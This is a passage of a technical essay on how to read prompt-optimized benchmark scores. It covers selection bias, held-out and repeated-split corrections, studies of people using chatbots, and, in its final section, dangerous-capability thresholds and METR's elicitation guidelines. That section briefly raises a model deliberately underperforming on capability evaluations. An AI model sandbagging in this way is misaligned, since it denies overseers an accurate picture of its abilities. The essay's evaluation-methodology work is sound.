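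Sampling error remains, and it is large with 64 items. When two prompts are tested on the same items, the standard error of the gain is roughly √(*q*/*n*), where *q* is the share of items on which their results differ and *n* is the number of items. If *q* is 20%, the standard error is 5.6 points with 64 items and 2.2 with 400. Detecting a gain of a few points therefore requires several hundred held-out items.

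The remedy also works only once. If the evaluator sees a disappointing held-out score and tries another prompt from the optimizer on the same items, their scores now influence which prompt is chosen. Each further attempt brings back some of the bias.

A held-out score also can't show whether a better prompt was available. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate three quantities that are easy to confuse, in a study of how companies choose between versions of a product. Suppose the winning prompt scored 67%, its true accuracy is 60%, and the best prompt in the set has a true accuracy of 62%. Then:

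- the score overstates the accuracy of the chosen prompt by 7 points;
- it overstates the accuracy of the best prompt by 5 points;
- the evaluator loses 2 points by using the wrong prompt, a loss known as regret.

The first number is always the sum of the other two. A held-out set corrects the 7-point error and gives an unbiased estimate of the 60%, which is slightly below the best-case performance of 62%. An evaluator who wants a limit on capability should therefore expect the held-out score to be below it, even if the search tried the best prompt.

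### Repeated splits

Setting aside several hundred items may be too expensive when labels are scarce. Repeated splitting lets the same items serve for both choosing and scoring, though never at the same time:

1. Stop the search and keep a shortlist of prompts.
2. Run every prompt on the shortlist on a set of items that the search didn't use.
3. Divide those items at random into two halves. Find the best prompt on one half and record its score on the other.
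4. Repeat with new random halves and average the recorded scores.

Because each recorded score comes from items that weren't used to make that choice, the average is free of the bias that comes from picking the winner. Using more splits makes the average depend less on the luck of any one split, but adding more soon helps little because all the splits share the same items. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, going from one split to five narrowed the confidence interval by 22%, and going from five to ten narrowed it by another 4%.

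The method runs every shortlisted prompt on every item, so a shortlist of ten needs ten times as many model calls as scoring one winner. It also picks each winner using only half the items, so it picks less well than an evaluator who uses them all. The average therefore tends to be a little too low for the prompt that the evaluator finally deploys, and it may combine scores from several prompts.

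Repeated splitting uses a fixed shortlist of prompts, so it doesn't capture the variation between searches. It also doesn't remove the bias introduced if the optimizer already used these items to write or filter the prompts. Nested cross-validation is more thorough because it repeats the entire search in each division of the data. It estimates the tune-then-deploy performance θ(*B*) more directly, but Zhang and colleagues needed 20 complete searches to do this for a single model on a single subject.

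Corrections like these can add noise to a score even when they require no extra computation. Berman and colleagues compared several of them in simulations with two options. Cross-fitting, which also chooses on one part of the data and scores on another, removed bias best when the options were equal or moderately different. When one option was far better, the uncorrected score did best, because luck seldom decided the winner and the correction mostly added noise. Picking the option with the highest score on all the data worked best for deciding which one to use. For prompts, this suggests choosing the winner with all the available development items and correcting only the reported score.

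### What SIREN corrects

Zhang and colleagues' SIREN is a version of repeated splitting that gives every shortlisted prompt a weight that rises with its score on the first half, then takes the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the second half. If only the best prompt is picked and two are nearly tied, the winner changes from split to split. In simulation, the usual 95% intervals then contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time. With smooth weights, they contained it close to 95% of the time.

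The main test used 11 open models on the Math and Law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two optimizers, random search and one from DSPy, each ran with four budgets between 500,000 and 6.5 million tokens, which gave 176 combinations of model, subject, optimizer and budget. For each combination, Zhang and colleagues calculated a reference value by applying SIREN's weighting rule to 100,000 random splits of the full table of scores.

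The highest score on the shortlist exceeded this reference by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and the optimizer. When used to judge whether tuning had improved on the default's accuracy, the highest score agreed with the reference in only 109 of the 176 cases, while SIREN's estimate agreed in 167.

Much of the gap in these figures comes from the weighting rule, so they are weaker evidence of selection bias than they appear. SIREN uses a softmax, which weights each prompt in proportion to exp(score/τ), and the main experiments set the temperature τ to 1. Because accuracies lie between 0 and 1, the weights hardly differ at this temperature. For example, two prompts that score 0.30 and 0.40 get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%, so their weighted average is 0.3525, close to the plain average of 0.35. Even if the second prompt's true accuracy were exactly 0.40, its score would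 exceed the reference, which is the weighted average, by nearly five points.

So the reference is close to the average of the shortlist, while most developers would deploy the best prompt on it. In one extreme case, Qwen2.5-7B on Math with random search and the smallest budget, the reference was 21.3% and the highest score was 32.4%. When Zhang and colleagues picked the best prompt using half of the items and scored it on the other half, it still averaged 32.3%, so almost none of the 11-point gap came from luck. The reference was lower because the shortlist contained some bad prompts.

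Zhang and colleagues also tested ordinary repeated splitting, in which one prompt wins each split, which allows the same comparison for the whole experiment. The figures below are averages over 11 models and four budgets, in percentage points.

| Subject and optimizer | Highest score minus reference | Repeated splitting minus reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | 3.06 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
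| Math, DSPy | 1.43 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Law, DSPy | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

Splitting the items repeatedly removes the luck from the winning prompt's score, but each split still uses a single prompt. The last column is therefore a rough upper limit on the selection bias. It is slightly too large because picking a prompt on half the items also leads to slightly worse choices. By this measure, selection bias could explain nearly all of the excess for Law with DSPy but only about a quarter for Math with random search. The rest is the difference between using the best prompt and using a nearly random one from the shortlist.

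Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the distinction, and in an appendix they compare each method with its own target instead of a common one. The highest score then has an average error of 0.22 points, against 0.24 for SIREN, and both correctly indicate whether tuning helped in 165 of the 176 cases. Most of the highest score's apparent mistakes about whether tuning helped therefore came from comparing it with a target it doesn't estimate.

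However, the appendix probably understates the selection bias. It treats the scored items as the whole population, so any luck a prompt had on those items counts as true accuracy. The real bias in this experiment is probably between 0.2 points and the 0.7 to 0.9 points in the table. That is small, but these evaluation sets were separate from the search and fairly large (Law has about 1,100 questions). Scores from an optimizer's own validation set can be much further off, as they were with GEPA.

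A lower temperature would make SIREN's estimate more relevant to someone who intends to deploy the top prompt. At τ = 0.1, the prompt that scores 0.40 gets 73% of the weight instead of 52.5%. However, the weights also start to jump between near-tied prompts, which the softmax was meant to prevent.

It is harder to tell how close SIREN comes to θ(*B*). Zhang and colleagues ran one check on Law with Qwen3-8B, repeating the search on five development sets with two random seeds each. The returned prompts averaged 35.2% on further items, and SIREN's estimate from a single search was 35.0%. But five development sets are too few to confirm that the two are this close, since the 95% interval for the gap between SIREN's weighted rule and the returned prompts ran from about −3 to +2 points.

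PromptEval, which estimates a full grid of results from a few cells, doesn't remove selection bias either. With the complete grid, its estimate for the best prompt is the highest score. With 5% of the cells, on Math with DSPy, its estimate was more than 8 points below even SIREN's reference, because the Rasch model pulls good prompts toward the average when it has little data.

### A bootstrap of the maximum

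An evaluator with no fresh items can still ask whether the best prompt's gain is larger than luck alone would produce. White's Reality Check, a test from econometrics, answers this by simulating the luck. Marchenko and Somov apply it to prompts in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, as follows:

1. Draw a new sample of items from the test set, with replacement, and use the same sample for every prompt.
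2. Calculate each prompt's gain over the default on this sample, and subtract the gain it had on the original test set. Only sampling error remains.
3. Record the largest of these errors.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The average of the recorded values is the gain that chance gives the best prompt. The share of them that equal or exceed the observed gain is the p-value.

The simulation uses the same samples for all the prompts, so it preserves the correlations between their errors without requiring an estimate of ρ. It requires no new model calls if the evaluator saved every prompt's result on every item.

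Marchenko and Somov used it on three classification benchmarks, with prompts from several optimizers and some hand-made edits. They measured balanced accuracy on the group of items where the model does worst: comments about one identity group on CivilComments, one genre of text on MultiNLI (a test of whether one sentence contradicts another), and one language in a set of toxic comments. All gains are in percentage points.

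| Benchmark | Prompts | Best gain | Average gain by chance | 95th percentile by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 36 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 0.74 |
| MultiNLI | 33 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.014 |
| Multilingual toxicity | 20 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 0.13 |

On CivilComments, luck alone would produce a score at least as high as the best prompt's about three times out of four. On MultiNLI, that would happen about once in 70 times, so the gain there is probably real.

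The gains from chance are large partly because the worst group contains only some of the items. For balanced accuracy on the whole test set, they are about a third as big. The conclusion about CivilComments stays the same, because the best gain over all its items was 0.7 points and chance alone gives 0.8.

A prompt can fail the test and still improve accuracy for some groups. On multilingual toxicity, one of GEPA's prompts raised accuracy on Amharic, the worst language under the default, by a statistically significant 6.1 points. German then became the worst language, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points and the test did not detect the improvement.

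The test also doesn't give a corrected gain. Subtracting the 1.4 points from the 3.8 on MultiNLI and reporting 2.4 would usually take away too much, because the 1.4 is calculated as if no prompt were better than the default. When prompts really differ, luck has less effect on which one is chosen, as in Hu and Tang's formula.

The test also needs complete results for every candidate, including the discarded ones, and an optimizer's logs often lack them. MIPROv2 scores most combinations only on a small batch, and GEPA drops many revisions after testing them on three items. Leaving out the discarded candidates makes the gain from chance look too small. If the optimizer wrote later prompts in response to earlier results on the same items, resampling a fixed list of prompts also doesn't reproduce that process.

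Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, used a similar simulation on the optimizers' own validation scores and then checked the results on held-out items. They tested GEPA and SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice placed before the prompt, with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. On HotpotQA, GEPA's validation gain was 1.3 points, less than the 2.6 typical by chance, and its held-out score was slightly below the default's. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, SkillOpt gained 6.0 points in validation, close to the 6.2 typical by chance, and 0.4 on held-out items. GEPA's validation gain on MATH-500 was also 6.0 points, but the typical chance gain there was 1.9. It was the only validation gain that clearly exceeded chance and the only one that carried over to the held-out items.

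Even a large validation gain needs to be checked on new items. With a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt raised the score on HotpotQA's selection items from 0.620 to 0.776, but the held-out score fell by 3.2 points. Giummarra and colleagues hadn't saved the data needed to simulate chance gains for that run. In general, if the simulation shows that chance could explain a gain, there is little reason to spend money on further testing. A gain larger than chance would be expected to produce is worth testing on held-out items.

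### Gains that new items can't check

Testing a prompt on new items from the same benchmark removes selection bias, but the task, the scoring rule and the model stay the same. The prompt's gain can be real and still depend on one of these.

An experiment at the forecasting platform Metaculus had both problems. Wilson, an engineer there, built an optimizer that tried 100 prompts on 112 forecasting questions and then tested the best ones on 230 other questions. Answering 50% every time scored 0, and matching the forecasts of Metaculus's human community scored 38.8. The control was a prompt Metaculus already used in its own bots.

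For DeepSeek-R1, the two best prompts from the search scored 16.3 and 18.1 on the new questions, and the control scored 20.3. The margins of error overlap, so the optimized prompts weren't clearly worse, but any lead they had in the search disappeared on the new questions, as is typical of selection bias. The control was also hard to beat, since a bot using it had recently won a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters.

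GPT-4.1-nano, a much weaker model, seemed to benefit the most, but the size of its gain depends on which optimized prompt is counted. The control scored −6.4. The prompt that came first in the search scored 0.4, with a margin of error of about 7 points, and the one that came second scored 11.7. Reporting 11.7 as the result of optimization means choosing the better of the two prompts by their scores on the test questions, which brings back a little of the bias the test was meant to remove.

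GPT-4.1 did better on new questions with both optimized prompts (21.5 and 19.7) than with the control (15.0). Wilson then tested the same two prompts on other models. The prompts beat the control on GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, which are also from OpenAI, but did worse on DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Wilson treats this pattern as tentative because many of the differences were small. If the pattern is real, testing GPT-4.1 on thousands more questions would not have revealed it.

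Marchenko and Somov found four optimized prompts that produced significant gains on the initially worst group with Gemma 3 12B, the model used in the search. They ran the same prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, which were about as accurate as Gemma with the default prompt. None of the gains held on either model, and three of the eight results were significant losses. Selection bias could explain why the gains disappeared, but not the significant losses. The prompts had probably corrected errors specific to Gemma. Four prompts are too few to show how common this is.

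A gain can depend on the scoring rule in the same way. GEPA raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%, and the gain held on new problems. But Giummarra and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers that were complete and in a form the scoring program could read, and much less to better mathematics. Someone reading the answers might see little improvement. With Qwen3.8-27B, GEPA's gain on the same benchmark was 7.6 points and reflected more problems solved correctly. You couldn't tell the two cases apart from the scores on new problems alone.

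Marchenko and Somov recommend seven checks for gains on the worst group. Four concern how the groups are defined, but the other three are useful for almost any optimized score. The first is to report how much the best of the prompts tried would be expected to gain by chance. The second is to look at overall accuracy alongside the measure that improved. On CivilComments, 31 of the 36 prompts significantly changed accuracy on whichever class the model handled worse, toxic or harmless comments, but none significantly raised overall balanced accuracy. They mostly changed how readily the model called a comment toxic. The third is to run the winning prompt on another model, which cost less than $2.50 per benchmark.

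Whether a failed transfer matters depends on what the score is for. A company that will run its prompt only on Gemma 3 12B loses nothing if the prompt fails on GPT-4o-mini. But it needs to repeat the test when it changes models, and providers of hosted models sometimes change a model without changing its name.

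## Estimating what users would get

A held-out score estimates the accuracy of a prompt that someone has already chosen. But most chatbot users write their own prompts, so measuring how well they do requires data on people as well as on the model. Collecting data on people is slower and more expensive than running an optimizer, but a model's accuracy when tested alone is a poor guide to the accuracy of the people using it.

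### Sampling prompts and people

The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the group of users and the task they bring to the model.
2. Give members of that group a goal and record what they type, or sample prompts from the logs of a product they already use.
3. Fix their effort (time, pay, number of messages) and their feedback, meaning what they can learn about whether an answer was right.
4. Either run the recorded prompts through the model and score its replies, or have people work with the model and score their final answers.
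5. Report how accuracy varies across people as well as the average.

Researchers' prompts can differ greatly from users' prompts. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 cases written by clinicians to test OpenAI's consumer health tool, which gave insufficiently urgent advice in 52% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the prompts, which forced a choice between A, B, C and D and discouraged the model from asking clarifying questions, resembled an exam. Few patients write that way, so the 52% is a weak estimate of how often patients in an emergency would get advice that isn't urgent enough.

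Effort and feedback matter because they define how motivated the user is. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), 2,059 people tried to reproduce a target image with an image generator. They could see the target beside their earlier attempts, and the top fifth earned an $8 bonus on top of their $4 payment. Those are good conditions for improving a prompt, but someone asking a chatbot about chest pain has no target to compare the answer with.

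Running recorded prompts through a model is cheap, and an evaluator can repeat it whenever a new model comes out. But it works well only for opening messages, because later messages in a recorded conversation respond to what the earlier model wrote. It also doesn't measure what people do with the reply. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read a model's analysis, but in 59% of cases their beliefs didn't change.

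If each person answers several questions, the sampling error depends heavily on the number of people. With *h* people giving *t* answers each, and a correlation of *r* between two answers from the same person, the standard error of the average accuracy *p* is roughly:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*t* − 1)*r*) / (*ht*))

Suppose accuracy is 45% and *r* is 0.2. Then 600 answers from 300 people have a standard error of 2.2 points, while 600 answers from 50 people have one of 3.6. It is usually better to recruit more people and ask each of them less. (The formula ignores the choice of questions, which adds its own error.)

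### Medical advice with and without people

The best-known study of this kind is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). In it, 1,298 UK adults each received up to two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. They had to choose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

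When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and significantly worse at naming a condition.

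The transcripts show that a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Accuracy therefore fell by roughly 26 points because the model didn't produce the answer it could give when it had the whole scenario. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

Incomplete descriptions explain part of the first loss. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Doctors ask questions to get the information that patients leave out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what patients say and what a model needs.

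Some of the gap in identifying conditions may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any listed condition was relevant, which favors long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The course of action was a single choice among five options, so the smaller gap there, of at least 12 points, is probably the fairer comparison. The ten scenarios, all about common conditions, also cover only a small part of medicine.

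### Benchmark questions with and without people

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) reports a similar comparison on 396 MMLU questions. Each participant saw a question and had to discuss it with a chatbot before answering. The "alone" columns below give the model's accuracy when it received the full question and could answer in its own words. The other columns give people's accuracy when they went straight to the chatbot. All figures are percentages.

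| Subject | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b alone | People with Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 99 | 92 | 88 | 86 |
| High-school mathematics | 85 | 70 | 64 | 62 |
| College mathematics | 73 | 52 | 41 | 46 |
| Conceptual physics | 97 | 84 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 72 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama model by 25 points on average when the models were tested alone, but by only 9 points when people worked with them. When participants first attempted each question themselves, the gap fell to 5 points.

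Participants using GPT-4o answered less accurately than it did alone, while those using Llama made up for some of its mistakes. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the participant got a question wrong that GPT-4o could reliably answer alone. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of them. Participants had often asked a related but different question, or left out a number that the problem needed. When participants got a question right that a model nearly always failed alone, the model had produced the right answer in almost half the conversations, because of the participant's wording or a follow-up.

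Chang and colleagues disabled copy-and-paste, reasoning that people with a real question usually have it in their heads rather than on the screen. That seems true of a patient but not of a student with a worksheet. For users who paste, the model's score on the full question is a better estimate of what they would get. Pay seems to matter less than pasting, since a bonus of ten cents per right answer raised accuracy by only about three points in pilots.

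Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalyzed these data and concluded that people with GPT-4o do better than GPT-4o alone, which seems to contradict the table. The difference comes from the prompt. They put GPT-4o's solo accuracy at 71%, which matches its average in ChatBench when it had to reply with a single letter. Its average on the same questions with free-form answers is 87%. People with GPT-4o averaged about 78%, which is above the model's single-letter average but below its free-form average. Any claim about what people add to a model therefore depends on which prompt was used to test the model alone.

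### Simulated users

Studies with people are expensive, so many evaluators have a second language model play the user. When Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. The simulated patients' results on each scenario also had no relationship to the real participants' results.

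*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports similar problems in customer service. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative, supplied all their details at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often than with people. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing a customer.

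The error varies, so an evaluator cannot simply subtract it. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated users made an agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. The simulations were also least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

Training a simulator on real conversations improves its predictions. Chang and colleagues' simulator initially predicted people's accuracy on each question less well than the model's solo score did. Its correlations were about 0.4, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o's solo score and 0.61 for Llama's. After fine-tuning on ChatBench conversations, the simulator's correlations rose to 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama, clearly better than the solo score for GPT-4o and slightly better for Llama. The fine-tuning required thousands of human conversations.

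### Why an optimizer is a poor stand-in for a user

Even a user who tries hard works differently from an optimizer in most of the ways that affect accuracy, so an optimized score may not be a good estimate of what motivated users would get.

An optimizer changes the instructions but not the test item, so the model always receives the complete chess puzzle. Users write both the instructions and the item. Much of the performance loss in both human studies occurred when users wrote the item, and optimizing the instructions on a benchmark would not reveal that loss.

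An optimizer also has access to the right answers. Wilson's optimizer for forecasting questions gave a model its own reasoning on the questions where it had scored worst, along with a request for a better prompt. To get scores immediately, he treated the community's forecasts as the true probabilities. An ordinary user who asks a chatbot for a forecast may wait months to find out whether it was good.

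The expected best of *k* tries estimates what users would get only if they can recognize the best one, and Bean and colleagues' participants mostly couldn't. In their study, 34.0% of the conditions the chatbots suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of those the participants finally listed, so the participants did only slightly better than by picking suggestions at random.

People have an advantage in being able to continue the conversation by adding a forgotten symptom, questioning a step that looks wrong or asking for a simpler explanation. An optimized prompt could tell the model to ask for missing details, but on an ordinary benchmark nobody replies. With Llama-3.1-8b, people in ChatBench beat the model's solo accuracy on 44% of questions and fell below it on 39%. With GPT-4o, they beat it on 15% and fell below it on 57%. An optimized score is therefore more likely to overestimate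 than underestimate what a motivated user gets, especially with a strong model, but it isn't a strict upper limit.

### The same request in different words

Even users who include everything the model needs will word their requests differently. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) collected everyday requests and made ten paraphrases of each, which people checked for meaning and fluency. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with its own, so a score of 50 means parity with GPT-4.

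Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.2. If the worst of the 11 wordings counted for each request, it scored 9.4, and if the best counted, 54.9. Cao and colleagues also calculated the averages for smaller sets of wordings:

| Wordings tried | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 37.3 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 42.0 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 47.6 |
| 11 | 9.4 | 54.9 |

A user who tries three wordings and recognizes the best response gains about 13 points, according to this table. The true gain is probably smaller because of selection bias, which also makes the worst wording look worse than it is.

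It was very hard to tell in advance which wording would fail. Almost none of the worst wordings were shared by all seven models. When Llama-2-70B-chat had to identify the better of its own best and worst wordings for a request, it was right 59% of the time, and the other models did little better than chance. Asking the Llama models to improve the prompts lowered their average scores by 10 to 14 points.

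These models are now mostly of historical interest, and GPT-4's paraphrases aren't a sample of what users write. Picking the worst wording separately for each request is still useful because it shows how poor a result an unlucky user could get, which a single prompt's average over a whole benchmark can't show.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) studied this difference between single questions and averages more closely in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, the first of the Wharton School's Prompting Science reports. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, 100 times per prompt. Starting the prompt with "Please" instead of "I order you to" raised or lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on individual questions by as much as 60 points, but these differences cancelled out over the whole set.

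With 100 runs per prompt, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 7 points, so chance doesn't explain a 60-point shift, even on questions picked for having the largest differences. But users can't apply this result because they can't know whether politeness will help with a particular question.

The repeated runs also distinguish a model that always answers the same 60% of the questions correctly from one that answers every question correctly 60% of the time. Both average 60%, but if a question counts as passed only when all 100 answers are right, the first model scores 60% and the second scores close to zero. Under that standard, the GPT-4o models did barely better than guessing in most conditions. Average accuracy is the relevant measure for someone who asks once and acts on the answer, but someone who builds an automatic process on the model's answers may need the stricter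 standard.

### When an optimized score does describe users

When a company builds a fixed prompt into a product, users don't write the instructions themselves. The optimized score then does describe the performance customers get, provided the evaluator tests that prompt on messages customers actually send.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the company's part can matter. In Google's health app, 802 US adults prepared for a doctor's appointment with either an agent that followed a structured workflow or a minimally prompted chatbot on the same language model. Blinded clinicians and the participants themselves both rated the agent higher. But clinicians and participants often disagreed about which conversations were good, so an optimizer that improved one group's ratings might not improve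 the other's.

Good prompts can also spread. Metaculus put the control prompt from Wilson's experiment in a template bot that anyone entering its tournament could start from. For people who copy a prompt like that, its accuracy is the right estimate of what they would get.

An evaluator can calculate how many users would have to copy the best prompt to change which model scores higher on average. In the earlier example, typical performance was 56.7% for model A and 66.7% for model B, and their best prompts scored 78% and 70%. If a share *c* of users copies the best prompt and the rest write their own, the averages become 56.7 + 21.3*c* for A and 66.7 + 3.3*c* for B. Ranking the models by their optimized scores puts A first, but A has the higher average only if more than about 56% of users copy.

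Widely shared prompting advice isn't always good, either. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have often advised users to give a chatbot a role, such as tax expert. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, the fourth Prompting Science report tested this on six models and found no consistent gain in accuracy. When given the wrong expert role, some models refused to answer certain questions in more than 10 of 25 attempts.

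### Whether newer models make skill matter less

The human studies above used models that are now old. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026. Such delays are common and getting worse. *Frontier Lag* (2026) used an index of general capability to compare the strongest model in each of about 12,500 papers with the strongest available at the time. The gap was 2.9 times as wide in April 2026 as in April 2023.

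The gap between models and their users may have since closed, because better models understand clumsy prompts. The evidence mostly supports this for prompting tricks. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that asking a model to "think step by step" gave small average gains on models without built-in reasoning and almost none on reasoning models. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) tested one elaborate prompt on three generations of models and found that its advantage didn't last. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions are almost always less sensitive to wording than the base models they come from.

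The trend isn't uniform. The same paper found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, were more sensitive than ordinary ones in all four families it compared. Many recent open models have this design. The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that newer models need fewer carefully chosen examples but are still sensitive to the requested output format, the available tools and how a conversation is divided into turns.

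More importantly, people in the human studies lost accuracy by leaving out information and not recognizing good answers, more than by not knowing prompting tricks. A model can't account for a symptom the user hasn't mentioned unless it asks. Newer models may ask more often, but Tan and colleagues' result suggests that in 2026 a structured workflow could still improve considerably on a chatbot alone.

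Riedl and Weidmann's analysis partly supports the argument. Working with a model narrowed the gap between people of high and low ability by about 59%, so skill at solving problems alone mattered less. But they also found a separate skill of working with the model, and at least 38% of the variation in it was unrelated to how well people did alone. People who were better at inferring what the model knew got more out of it, though they were no better at answering the questions by themselves. The study used GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b, so the relative importance of the two skills may have changed since.

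A newer model doesn't always start from a higher score either. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 medical cases, without users, and found no overall improvement from older to newer models.

The size of the gap for today's best models is therefore an open question. An evaluator could cheaply answer part of it by sending a current model the opening messages that people wrote, which are included in ChatBench, and comparing its accuracy with its score on the complete questions. If the two are close, the model can handle questions the way people ask them. If they aren't, the evaluator should read the replies before attributing the gap to the model, since some will be requests for the missing number, which only a person can supply.

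## Judging whether a model reaches a risk threshold

Some AI developers have promised to add safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking. A model reaches "High" if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI must then put safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, and OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

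Evaluators test for dangerous abilities with safer tasks, such as hacking puzzles or virology questions, and compare the score with a threshold they set in advance. They need a measure closer to best-case than typical performance, because the dangerous user may be the rare one who finds the best prompt. A low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the search for prompts was poor.

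### What a failed search shows

If an optimizer finds a prompt that gets a model to break into a test server, the evaluator knows that the model can do so with that prompt and the tools it was given. A failed search doesn't show that the model lacks this ability, because another team might later find a prompt that works.

Percentages have the same asymmetry. Let *M* be the best-case performance over a stated set of prompts, and *s*(*â*) the true accuracy of the prompt that the search returned. That prompt belongs to the set, so *s*(*â*) ≤ *M*. A held-out score estimates *s*(*â*) without selection bias, so its lower confidence limit is also a lower confidence limit for *M*. Its upper confidence limit is not an upper confidence limit for *M*, because it applies only to the accuracy of the prompt that the search returned.

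In Dumitrescu and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, GPT-4.1 Mini scored more than 27 points higher with prompts written by GPT-5 than with prompts it wrote itself. An evaluator who took the lower score as the model's ceiling would have underestimated it by at least that much.

Calling the best score found an upper bound requires three further premises:

1. Nobody who matters will search much harder than the evaluator did.
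2. The search covered the methods that others would use, including tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning (further training of the model on examples).
3. No technique that appears before the next evaluation will raise the score past the threshold.

All of this also assumes that the model isn't deliberately underperforming, which a better prompt may not cure.

Developers have largely accepted the argument. OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and repeats this in its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law.

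High scores also need careful interpretation. The tasks are only stand-ins for dangerous activities, so a lower bound on a model's test score isn't automatically a lower bound on the danger it poses. A model may answer every virology question correctly and still be unable to guide a novice through an experiment. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has.

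### METR's guidelines

In March 2024 METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published example guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, without making the evaluator do all of that work. The evaluator gives the model basic fine-tuning and the best available tools, improves the setup on a development suite of tasks, and then runs it on a separate test suite. Along the way, the evaluator sorts the failures into three kinds:

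- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are refusals, cut-off instructions and a model that doesn't know today's date.
- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model might reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one kind of task that may cause trouble on another. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could make it careless elsewhere.

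On the development suite, the evaluator works on spurious failures, real failures, and tradeoffs. This stage can end once the spurious failures are gone and the evaluator has dealt with every other major type of failure, or with the five most important causes if new ones keep appearing. On the test suite, the evaluator still repairs spurious failures, either by fixing the fault and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success, but leaves real failures in the score. The evaluator can patch tradeoffs during the test, or try to fix them beforehand and accept whatever failures remain.

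Changing the setup after seeing test results would normally invalidate a held-out score. It's defensible here because an attacker would make the same easy repairs, and a fix that works on nearly every task doesn't reveal the answers to any of them. But the result is no longer a strict lower bound, because counting a failed run as a success credits the model with something it hasn't done. For example, a model that refused at the first step might have failed at the fifth.

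METR's categories of real and spurious failures also help in deciding which parts of an optimized prompt are legitimate. A line explaining how the tools work is legitimate because it fixes a spurious failure. METR classes the lack of a hint about a particular task as a real failure, so GEPA's notes on individual Terminal-Bench tasks would not be legitimate. Gains from a readable answer format, like those of DeepSeek V4 Flash on MATH-500, are weak evidence of better mathematics, but they count because an attacker can read a correct answer even when it is in the wrong format.

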